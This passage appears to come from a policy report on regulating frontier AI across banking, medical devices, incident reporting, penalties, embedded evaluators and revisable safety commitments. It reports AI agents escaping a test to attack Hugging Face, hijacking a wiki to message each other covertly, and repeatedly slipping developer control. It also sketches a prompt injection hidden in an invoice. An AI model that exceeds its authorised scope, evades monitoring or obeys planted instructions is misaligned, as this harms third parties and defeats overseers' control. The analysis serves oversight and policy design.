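DORA regulates the bank's contract closely enough to pass the content test for nesting, but the developer answers only to its customer, the software company. The ECB can hold the bank responsible because, as Buch reminded banks, they remain "fully accountable" for outsourced services. However, it cannot order the developer to fix anything.

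The result therefore depends on bargaining power. A bank that pays $5 million a year to a developer with $20 billion in revenue provides 0.025% of that revenue, which the developer could easily do without. If all 110 banks paid as much and insisted on the same clause, they would account for $550 million, or 2.75%. A legal deadline for fixing flaws would help them insist, because the developer could no longer turn to a less demanding bank. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested in December that regulators might eventually set such deadlines, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

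### Supervising the supplier

A bank also cannot tell from its contracts how many other banks depend on the same supplier. If 20 banks all rely on one model that fails on one day in 1,000, they will all lose it at once about every three years, whereas 20 separate systems with the same failure rate would almost never all fail on the same day.

DORA and a similar British law let officials supervise critical suppliers directly. In the EU, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and financial markets, decide which suppliers are critical. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), they consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, how heavily those customers depend on it and whether they could switch to another supplier.

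In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters in December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

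In Britain the Treasury designates critical suppliers to the financial sector, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them. The first four suppliers, designated from July 2026, belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Five more followed in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg. In January, a parliamentary committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). By early December the Treasury had designated cloud providers but no specialist AI developer.

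Google is a partial exception, because it trains frontier models and its cloud business is on both lists. But British regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system (The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*). They could examine whether banks would lose access to a Google model during an outage, but they would have little basis for examining how Google trained the model or whether it could help someone make a weapon. Similarly, a cloud provider can be responsible for delivering another developer's model reliably without being able to explain how that developer tested it.

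The designation process could also miss a developer. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. If most banks use a model through other software companies, as in the customer-service example, the registers may understate how much the banks depend on the model's developer. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that financial firms struggle to establish where they use AI.

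If the EU designated a developer, its lead overseer could demand information, inspect the company and recommend changes. A company that withheld information or refused an inspection would risk a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with $36.5 billion in annual turnover, that is up to $1 million a day, or about $180 million in total. A company that cooperated but rejected a recommendation would not face this penalty, but the overseer could publicise the refusal and national supervisors could, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. Losing the service would hurt the banks too, especially if they had no good substitute.

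Supervision may be weaker still when a provider's parent company is abroad. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. Similarly, an American developer's European subsidiary might handle sales and support while the parent company makes every decision about the model.

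### Medical devices and the missing standards

Product-safety law applies to the finished system. Under the AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to check the device before sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans would normally qualify. The Act separately treats certain uses as high-risk, such as deciding whether a person can get a loan.

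The manufacturer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and secure. A manufacturer that builds on a frontier model cannot do all of this alone, because it may not know what data the developer used or how the model fails. The Act therefore requires the manufacturer and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the manufacturer needs. This duty covers suppliers of general-purpose models, even those who publish their models openly. The developer's obligations again come from a contract, but the law gives the manufacturer a stronger argument than most customers have.

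The legal requirements are broad, and technical standards are supposed to make them specific. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard could explain how a manufacturer should measure it. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A manufacturer can comply without a standard, but it then has to persuade the outside body that its own methods are good enough.

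The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses, such as lending, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the duties for regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Commission gave two main reasons for proposing the delay: the standards and official guidance were late, and many countries had not yet set up the authorities and outside bodies that would apply the rules. It argued that keeping the original dates would expose companies to higher costs and legal uncertainty.

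The Commission originally wanted the duties to begin once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, or in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. The legislators fixed the dates instead, which lets companies plan for them, but the duties could again take effect before the standards are ready. Until then, medical devices still need approval under existing EU device law. The main gap is that the AI Act's additional requirements, including the written agreement with the model's developer, do not yet apply.

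### When everyone assumes that someone else has tested the model

When several regulators are involved, each may reasonably rely on the others. Suppose the bank's assistant can also read invoices and prepare payments, and a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice to change the account number. The AI Office examines whether the model could cause large-scale harm, and one stolen payment is too small to count. The developer has tested the model against hidden instructions, but not while it was connected to a payment system. The software company relies on the developer's results, and the bank checks mainly that the assistant answers customers correctly. The bank's supervisor confirms that the contract includes audit rights. These checks are all useful, but nobody has tested whether an instruction hidden in an invoice can make the assistant change the account number on a payment.

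The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) describes DORA and the AI Act as a "solid foundation" for handling the risks of highly capable models. But a gap remains between the two laws unless someone checks how the tests under one relate to the uses under the other. The authorities tell financial firms to track their dependence on outside technology, and plan to examine in 2027 how critical suppliers handle AI-related threats. Those examinations will not cover developers that have not been designated as critical suppliers.

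Direct supervision of suppliers can create a new gap in oversight. Vixio's *ESAs’ List Of Critical ICT Providers Marks A Key Milestone* warns that designated suppliers may argue that official oversight makes strong contract terms unnecessary. But the overseers focus on risks to the whole financial system, so they may miss a problem that affects one bank. If that bank had accepted the suppliers' argument, it would still be liable to its own supervisor but would have given up the contract rights it needed to investigate.

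### When a safety update disturbs an approved use

Regulators' demands can also conflict. Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that advises doctors on treating poisoning, and an outside body approved it when it ran on one version of a frontier model. The developer then discovers that people can trick this version into explaining how to make nerve agents, so it trains a new version to refuse such questions and replaces the old one everywhere. The new version is safer for the public, but it sometimes refuses to answer a doctor whose patient has swallowed a pesticide that works in a similar way to nerve agents.

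If the share of correct answers falls from 95% to 91%, the hospital gets 400 more wrong or missing answers in every 10,000. The manufacturer might not notice the drop before release if it tests each version on only 100 separate cases, because chance alone could easily explain a difference of four percentage points. With 1,000 cases for each version, the difference would be about 3.5 times its standard error, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

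The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, broadly an unplanned change that alters the system's purpose or affects whether it meets the Act's requirements. The manufacturer could therefore have to either withdraw its assistant until it is reassessed or ask the developer to keep running a model with a known danger.

Banks test each fix to their ordinary software before installing it, because a faulty one can stop payments. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that if AI finds too many critical flaws at once, banks may have to either leave some unfixed or cut back on testing and risk outages. The ECB's demand for faster fixes makes this choice more pressing.

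Regulators can approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a device manufacturer submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. The AI Act similarly exempts changes that the manufacturer planned and had assessed from the start. But a manufacturer can plan only for changes it expects, and the developer decides whether to alter the model. A better temporary solution for the hospital would be for the developer to keep the old version available to approved medical users while the manufacturer tests the new one. Few of these users are likely to seek help making a nerve agent, and the developer can monitor them more easily than it can monitor the general public.

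### What industry regulators need from a frontier rule

A bank supervisor or medical regulator could rely on a general rule for frontier developers if the rule supplied four things:

1. **Test results for a named version.** They should state which tools and safeguards the testers used and which risks they did not examine, so that the next regulator knows what remains.
2. **Notice of changes.** Developers should warn business customers before replacing a model and keep the old version available for a fixed period, with an exception for emergencies.
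3. **Fast incident reports.** DORA gives a bank at most 24 hours after learning of a major incident to make its first report. SB 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to inform California, and does not require it to inform its customers.
4. **Someone to settle conflicts.** One authority should decide, after hearing the industry regulator, whether a dangerous version may stay in limited use and for how long.

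The EU already has part of the first item, because signatories of its code explain their tests to the AI Office in a Model Report. But the code does not require them to send the report to bank supervisors or to the bodies that assess medical devices. Sending it to every customer would be risky, since a list of a model's weaknesses would also help attackers. The AI Office could instead give industry regulators confidential access to the parts they need.

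Sector regulators would still have to test how their own industries use frontier models. A frontier regulator can test how easily people can trick a model into describing a nerve agent, but trials with a hospital's AI assistant are needed to find out whether it tells doctors the right antidote.

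## Detecting a breach and making someone answer for it

Rules for banks, hospitals and developers will change little if a company can break them unnoticed. Enforcement has three steps: someone outside the company learns what happened, an authority establishes that it broke a rule, and a consequence follows. In the two-developer game, p was the chance that an enforcer catches a skipped safeguard. In practice it is the product of three chances:

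p = P(information) × P(finding) × P(consequence)

Suppose outsiders learn of 60% of breaches, a regulator can prove half of those, and a penalty follows in 80% of the proven cases. The probability that a breach is penalised is then p = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the penalty has to be more than four times what the company gained to deter it. If outsiders learned of only 5% of breaches, the penalty would have to be at least 20 times the gain, even if every breach they learned of was proven and penalised. For frontier AI, learning of the breach is the hardest step, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

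### Where the evidence comes from

Incident reports are the easiest evidence to collect, since the developer already has the records. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But a company reports only what it has noticed and considers serious enough, and it may fear that regulators will use the report against it. To reduce that fear, the European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

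Employees can reveal what their company overlooked or hid. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who warn the attorney general of a catastrophic danger, but it mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who happens to find a problem in the training code may have to rely on general employment law. Regulators also can't count on whistleblowers, because nobody knows when one will come forward.

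Illinois's yearly audits will be more regular but slow to detect breaches. An auditor who arrives in March may find that the company skipped a test the previous June and has released several models since.

Government testers learn what a model can do, not how its developer behaves. They also need access to the model on terms both sides accept. By July 2026 Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyse Mythos but was still negotiating with the Commission, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Commission wanted tests that would not endanger essential infrastructure or give the company sensitive information.

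### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can watch a developer's conduct as it happens. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

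METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can make METR remove information only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them, while a middle tier of evaluators sees more and can publish without permission.

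OpenAI reached agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. "Confidential" could cover much more than Anthropic's narrow categories. A delay can also push a critical report past a model's release, when it is too late to influence that release.

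METR gets most of its funding from donations and accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies, whereas an Illinois auditor will be paid by the company it audits. But an evaluator can lose its independence without taking money. Anthropic chose METR, and no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement. METR would then lose access to information that few other outsiders have, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Evaluators may also find it harder to criticise people they see every day.

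METR's right to object publicly to redactions is a partial answer, because it makes quiet censorship harder. Its record is another, since METR lists an exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

The team's size is a separate problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, though he would rather have them there than not. Suppose the company produces 400 relevant documents a month and the team can read 100. If only one document reveals an isolated lapse, the team has a 25% chance of reading it. If a breach leaves traces in five documents, the chance of reading at least one is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. A small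 team can therefore detect repeated lapses more reliably than isolated ones, provided the company does not steer its reading.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they report to a supervisor who can order changes, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Those findings could still lead to a legal case. If METR reported that Anthropic had skipped a test promised in its SB 53 framework, California's attorney general would have evidence of a violation.

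### Who heard about the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed that the reporting laws guarantee little. The attack began on July 9, 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Hugging Face detected it independently and told law enforcement before either company knew who was responsible, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association. Hugging Face told the public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models had carried out the attack.

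The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the code gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. On July 23 a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification, but EFE did not report when it was sent. On July 31 Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

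Both statements could be true. Virkkunen may have meant other incidents. This one also became public in two stages, first through Hugging Face's announcement and then through OpenAI's, so if OpenAI had notified the Commission on July 18, for example, it would have done so between the two. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline because they don't know when it notified the Commission or when it realised what its models had done.

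The dispute over whether the Act covers such tests also leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty. But one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. OpenAI would have had a better excuse for not reporting if the unreleased model had acted alone. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official took a broader view, saying that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

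The same doubts apply to other incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI did file a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. The Commission would not disclose when that report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

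OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack to California under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, which nobody suffered. The fourth requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

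OpenAI could dispute the first condition, since its models may just have used every available means to complete their task. The second is easier to meet, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape. Arnold and Llerena consider the third the hardest to meet because the damage was limited. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would not apply to an incident outside it.

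Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers could send a brief notice first and the details once they had contained the problem. Officials would also need the power to investigate, because they often cannot know which questions to ask until after an incident.

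California's experience supports that last point. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. His complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No incident report had given the public such a total, though these were not 80 separate cyberattacks. Bonta's office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions.

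Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, not directly under SB 53. He also has a binding agreement that applies only to OpenAI. He signed it when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and it required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

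No US federal AI law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack. Congress could learn about it from the companies' public statements and from witnesses, including METR, which testified to the Senate on September 30.

### Which penalties could change a decision

The penalties available to the authorities differ enormously. The table includes the Unfair Competition Law because California has used it against OpenAI.

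| Instrument | Who can act | Payment | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up to 3% of the preceding year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Public court case |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Developers that don't register may not operate models in the state |
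| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | Civil penalties | Published audit findings |
| California Unfair Competition Law | State attorney general | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Court orders and surrender of profits |
| White House Accord | Nobody | None | Embarrassment |

Anthropic's securities filing shows revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The quarter had 132,480 minutes, so the company took in about $128,000 a minute and would earn back California's maximum for one violation in

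$1,000,000 ÷ $128,000 ≈ 8 minutes

The European maximum is much higher, but it depends on the preceding year's turnover, which favours a company that is growing fast. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Four such quarters would make $5.6 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach 3% of that, or $168 million, which is about 22 hours' income at the 2026 rate. If its revenue for 2026 comes to $50 billion, a fine imposed in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion, or about eight days' income. The Commission could therefore impose a much larger fine by waiting until January 2027.

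A blocked release can cost as much. Suppose a new model would add 20% to revenue of $185 million a day. Each day of delay would then cost $37 million in revenue, or $1.1 billion a month. A company tempted to skip a month of testing would weigh that sum against the expected fine. At a 24% chance of punishment, as in the earlier example, the fine would have to exceed $4.6 billion to deter it. A maximum fine of $1.5 billion would be enough only if the chance were above about 74%, or if the chance stayed at 24% and less than a third of the extra revenue were profit.

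An order to hold the model back works better than a fine because it removes the company's gain from the breach. If the Commission withdrew a model until the developer had completed the month of testing it skipped, the developer would save no time, and the Commission would not have to calculate the right fine.

California's suit could also become expensive, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled. Counted that way, a false safety statement that misled a million people could cost each defendant $2.5 billion. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, which could affect every future model.

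The power to block or withdraw a model could change a company's decision to release it early. Europe's fines could also do so if the Commission were likely to detect the breach. California's consumer law could have the same effect if a court counted many separate violations or made OpenAI give up large profits. A single $1 million fine can persuade a company to file a report on time, because filing costs little, but it will not persuade a company to give up a month's lead over its competitors.

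### Grading companies from outside

No authority checked whether companies kept the pledges they made to the White House in 2023, so researchers later graded them on public evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored what each company had disclosed about its conduct against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

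A company that says nothing about its security may still have good security, and publishing too much could help a thief. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than compliance, but they show that the public had almost no way to check one of the most important promises.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. But the grades cover only the written frameworks, and a company could have a good framework and ignore it. Checking whether companies follow their frameworks would require the internal records that METR's team and Illinois's auditors can see.

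### When the enforcer does nothing

An authority with the evidence and power to punish a company may still not do so. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new AI powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Four months into enforcement, the Commission has asked many questions but has not fined any developer over safety.

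The remedy depends on which authority has failed to enforce the rules. National authorities enforce the AI Act against most high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets a loan. If one of them fails to do so, the Commission can take its government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines, though this usually takes years. The Commission itself enforces the rules for frontier models, and no higher regulator can take over a case. Its scientific panel can alert it to a danger, and companies that build on a model can complain, but neither can make it act. The European Parliament or a member state could sue it for inaction, but judges would probably leave it much freedom to choose its cases.

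No federal official can order California's attorney general to enforce SB 53, but other states can act against a developer under their own consumer laws. In August 2026, before California's Rob Bonta announced his investigation, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Most of those states have no frontier AI law. A federal preemption law that also blocked state consumer suits would remove this backup.

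American air pollution law deals more directly with regulators that fail to act. States do much of the enforcement under the Clean Air Act, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency can notify a state and a polluter of a violation and, after 30 days, take action itself. Citizens can also sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case in court.

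A frontier AI law could copy both arrangements. A federal regulator could take over if a state did not act within a fixed period, and a group such as the Midas Project could ask a court what a disputed sentence in a framework required. Legislators could let these private suits seek court orders but not damages, so that nobody would sue in the hope of a profitable settlement.

Citizens can sue factories over pollution partly because many large polluters have to file public monitoring reports. Most of an AI developer's test records are secret, and some would help attackers if the company published them. A court hearing a private suit against a developer would therefore need the power to let an independent expert examine the records in confidence.

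## Revising commitments without emptying them

A regulator or court can hold a company only to the commitment in force at the time. A developer that is about to miss one of its own safety targets may be able to lower the target first, and legislators can do the same for a whole country, as Germany's did in 2024. But some commitments turn out to be mistaken and have to change. How far others can rely on a commitment depends on who can change it, how much notice they must give and whether they may weaken it.

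### Treaties that change by vote

Countries usually have to ratify an amendment to a treaty before it binds them, which can take years. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for chemicals it already controls:

1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposed change to all parties at least six months before they meet.
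2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries voting support it.
3. The change binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

The whole procedure takes a little over a year. The UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 at which the parties agreed adjustments. The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. By 1992 the parties had turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996, except for uses they agreed were essential. They have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others could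 outvote it.

The parties cannot add a new chemical this way. In 2016 they added HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, through an amendment that each country had to ratify. The United States did not do so until 2022. An AI treaty could similarly let members change a compute threshold by vote but require ratification to cover something new, such as the computing power used to run AI agents.

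The voting rule would be harder to copy. The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power in the same way, a country with more than half of the parties' computing power could block any change. The later rule, which requires separate majorities from two groups of countries, would let countries without frontier developers block changes too.

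Shipping law speeds up amendments by treating a government's silence as acceptance. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted several amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none took effect, because too few countries formally accepted them. *Conventions*, from the UN's shipping agency (IMO), explains that the 1974 convention reversed the default for most technical rules, so an amendment now takes effect after a set period unless more than a third of the governments object or the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The period is normally two years and never less than one. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. A government that objects is not bound by the amendment, so the procedure is better at reducing delay than at overcoming opposition.

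### Changing laws, codes and company frameworks

The EU combines both methods. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission adopts the change itself after consulting national experts. The Act's chapter on such changes, *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, gives the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states) three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, block the change, or take away the Commission's power to make such changes.

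The Commission may raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But as leading models use more computing power, the Commission could argue that 10^25 operations no longer represents the state of the art and raise the threshold to 10^26. On the May 2026 estimates, that would leave three models presumed to pose systemic risk and remove the presumption from around fifteen others, which the Commission could still designate one at a time.

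The Act sets no fixed interval for reviewing the Code of Practice. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage reviews "as appropriate", particularly when new standards appear. A revised code could be weaker than the current one, but it would still have to cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Article 112 requires the European Commission to review the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year, but these lists do not contain the duties on frontier developers.

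*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory company to assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. In the assessment, the company must list any departures from its framework and look 12 months ahead. After an update, the company records what changed and why, and gives the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

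California's SB 53, as published by Public.Law, also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore weaken a safeguard on March 1 and tell the public on March 31. If it released a new model in between, it would have to summarise the steps it took to follow its framework, but that framework could be the weaker version.

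SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update some of the Act's definitions, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Legislators would have to pass a bill to make the changes. It would normally take effect the following January, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would probably not change the law before 2028.

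| Commitment | Who can change it | How long it takes | Can the change weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal limits on listed chemicals | The parties, by a two-thirds vote if necessary | A little over a year | Yes |
| Technical rules on ship safety | Governments, unless enough object | Usually 18 to 24 months | Yes |
| AI Act compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months after adoption | Yes |
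| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, with developers and experts | No fixed period | Yes, within the limits of the Act |
| SB 53 definitions | California Legislature and governor | Usually a year or more | Yes |
| Framework under the EU code | The company | AI Office gets it within five business days | Only if it remains state of the art |
| Framework under SB 53 | The company | Public gets it within 30 days | Yes, with a published justification |

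A sunset clause ends a commitment on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Finke sees this as a simple way to limit an AI treaty, since nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. But developers who expected the treaty to lapse could prepare for a burst of training as soon as it did, and companies would know exactly when to lobby against renewal. The AI Act uses the opposite default for the Commission's power over thresholds, which lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. If legislators were too divided to act, a safety rule with an ordinary sunset clause would lapse, but the Commission's power would continue.

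### Three rules for making changes

Under free revision, a company or government can change a commitment whenever it likes without explaining itself. Under revision with reasons, it can make the same change but must publish an explanation, as California requires. A ratchet permits only changes that make the commitment stricter.

US law bars the Energy Department from amending an efficiency standard to let a household appliance use more energy. A new administration tried to weaken the standard for air conditioners, but a federal appeals court stopped it in 2004. Only Congress could have removed that protection. The July FRONTIER Act did almost the opposite with its compute threshold, which the regulator could only raise, narrowing the law's coverage.

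A ratchet can also preserve bad rules. Suppose a developer's framework promises a filter that blocks requests containing long DNA sequences. The filter costs $20 million a year and turns away many legitimate biologists. Testers get dangerous help in 380 of 400 attempts with the filter on and 384 of 400 with it off, a difference of one percentage point. The margin of error is about three points, so the filter may stop no attempts at all, and it probably stops at most about four in 100.

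If the company could revise its commitments freely, it could drop the filter without telling anyone about the tests. If it had to give reasons, it would publish the results, and outsiders could ask whether the testers were skilled enough. But SB 53 does not specify what a justification must prove. The attorney general could penalise a company for publishing no justification, but would find it much harder to penalise one for publishing a poor justification.

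A strict ratchet would make the company keep paying for the filter. The $20 million could probably improve safety more if spent elsewhere, and other developers would learn not to promise any safeguard until they were certain it worked.

A better ratchet would apply to the level of protection and leave the company free to change the safeguards. The company could then drop the filter if it showed that the risk would not rise, or replace the filter with something at least as effective. EU law already tends toward this approach. Samwald and colleagues require frameworks to be "at least state-of-the-art" but welcome alternatives that give equal or better results more efficiently. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, lets the Commission limit some AI Act requirements for products covered by other EU laws that give equal protection, as long as overall protection does not fall.

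It is hard to prove that protection has stayed the same. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests show how easily a company could claim that it has, so the company should have to prove it to an outside assessor. In the filter example, the assessor might accept the change only if the company spent part of the savings on a safeguard that could stop those four attempts in 100.

The Montreal Protocol shows how members can loosen a rule without abandoning its purpose. From 2020, developed countries could use new HCFCs, an intermediate group of chemicals, only in small amounts to service existing cooling equipment. In 2018 the parties also allowed them for servicing old fire-protection equipment, as a solvent in making rocket engines and in sprays for treating burns (UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*). A technical panel had reported a continuing need, according to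 the decision published by UNEP. The parties could not have made these narrow exceptions if the rules could only be tightened.

The technical panel did not belong to the companies that wanted the exceptions, and the parties had to wait months for the change to take effect. Legislators could adapt both protections for AI. A developer could tighten its framework immediately, but a weaker version would take effect only 60 days after publication and would not apply to a model already in training. An outside assessor could use the 60 days to check the company's reasons for the change. The delay would matter most when a safeguard was about to hold up a valuable release, because a company then has the most to gain from weakening its rules.

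### Exceptions for a rival's release

Some companies also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must first confirm that a rival has done this. It can then lower its own requirements, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

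Anthropic used to have a similar clause. It has had little need for one since its February 2026 revision, because its promises to delay a model already depend on what competitors do.

A company can achieve much the same effect through how it defines danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve company policies, quotes Meta's threshold, which depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival had already released a model that could help with the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model no longer "uniquely" enabled it. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons instead compares the help a model gives with a "baseline of tools available in 2021". A rival's release in 2026 does not change that baseline, so OpenAI would have to use the exception openly.

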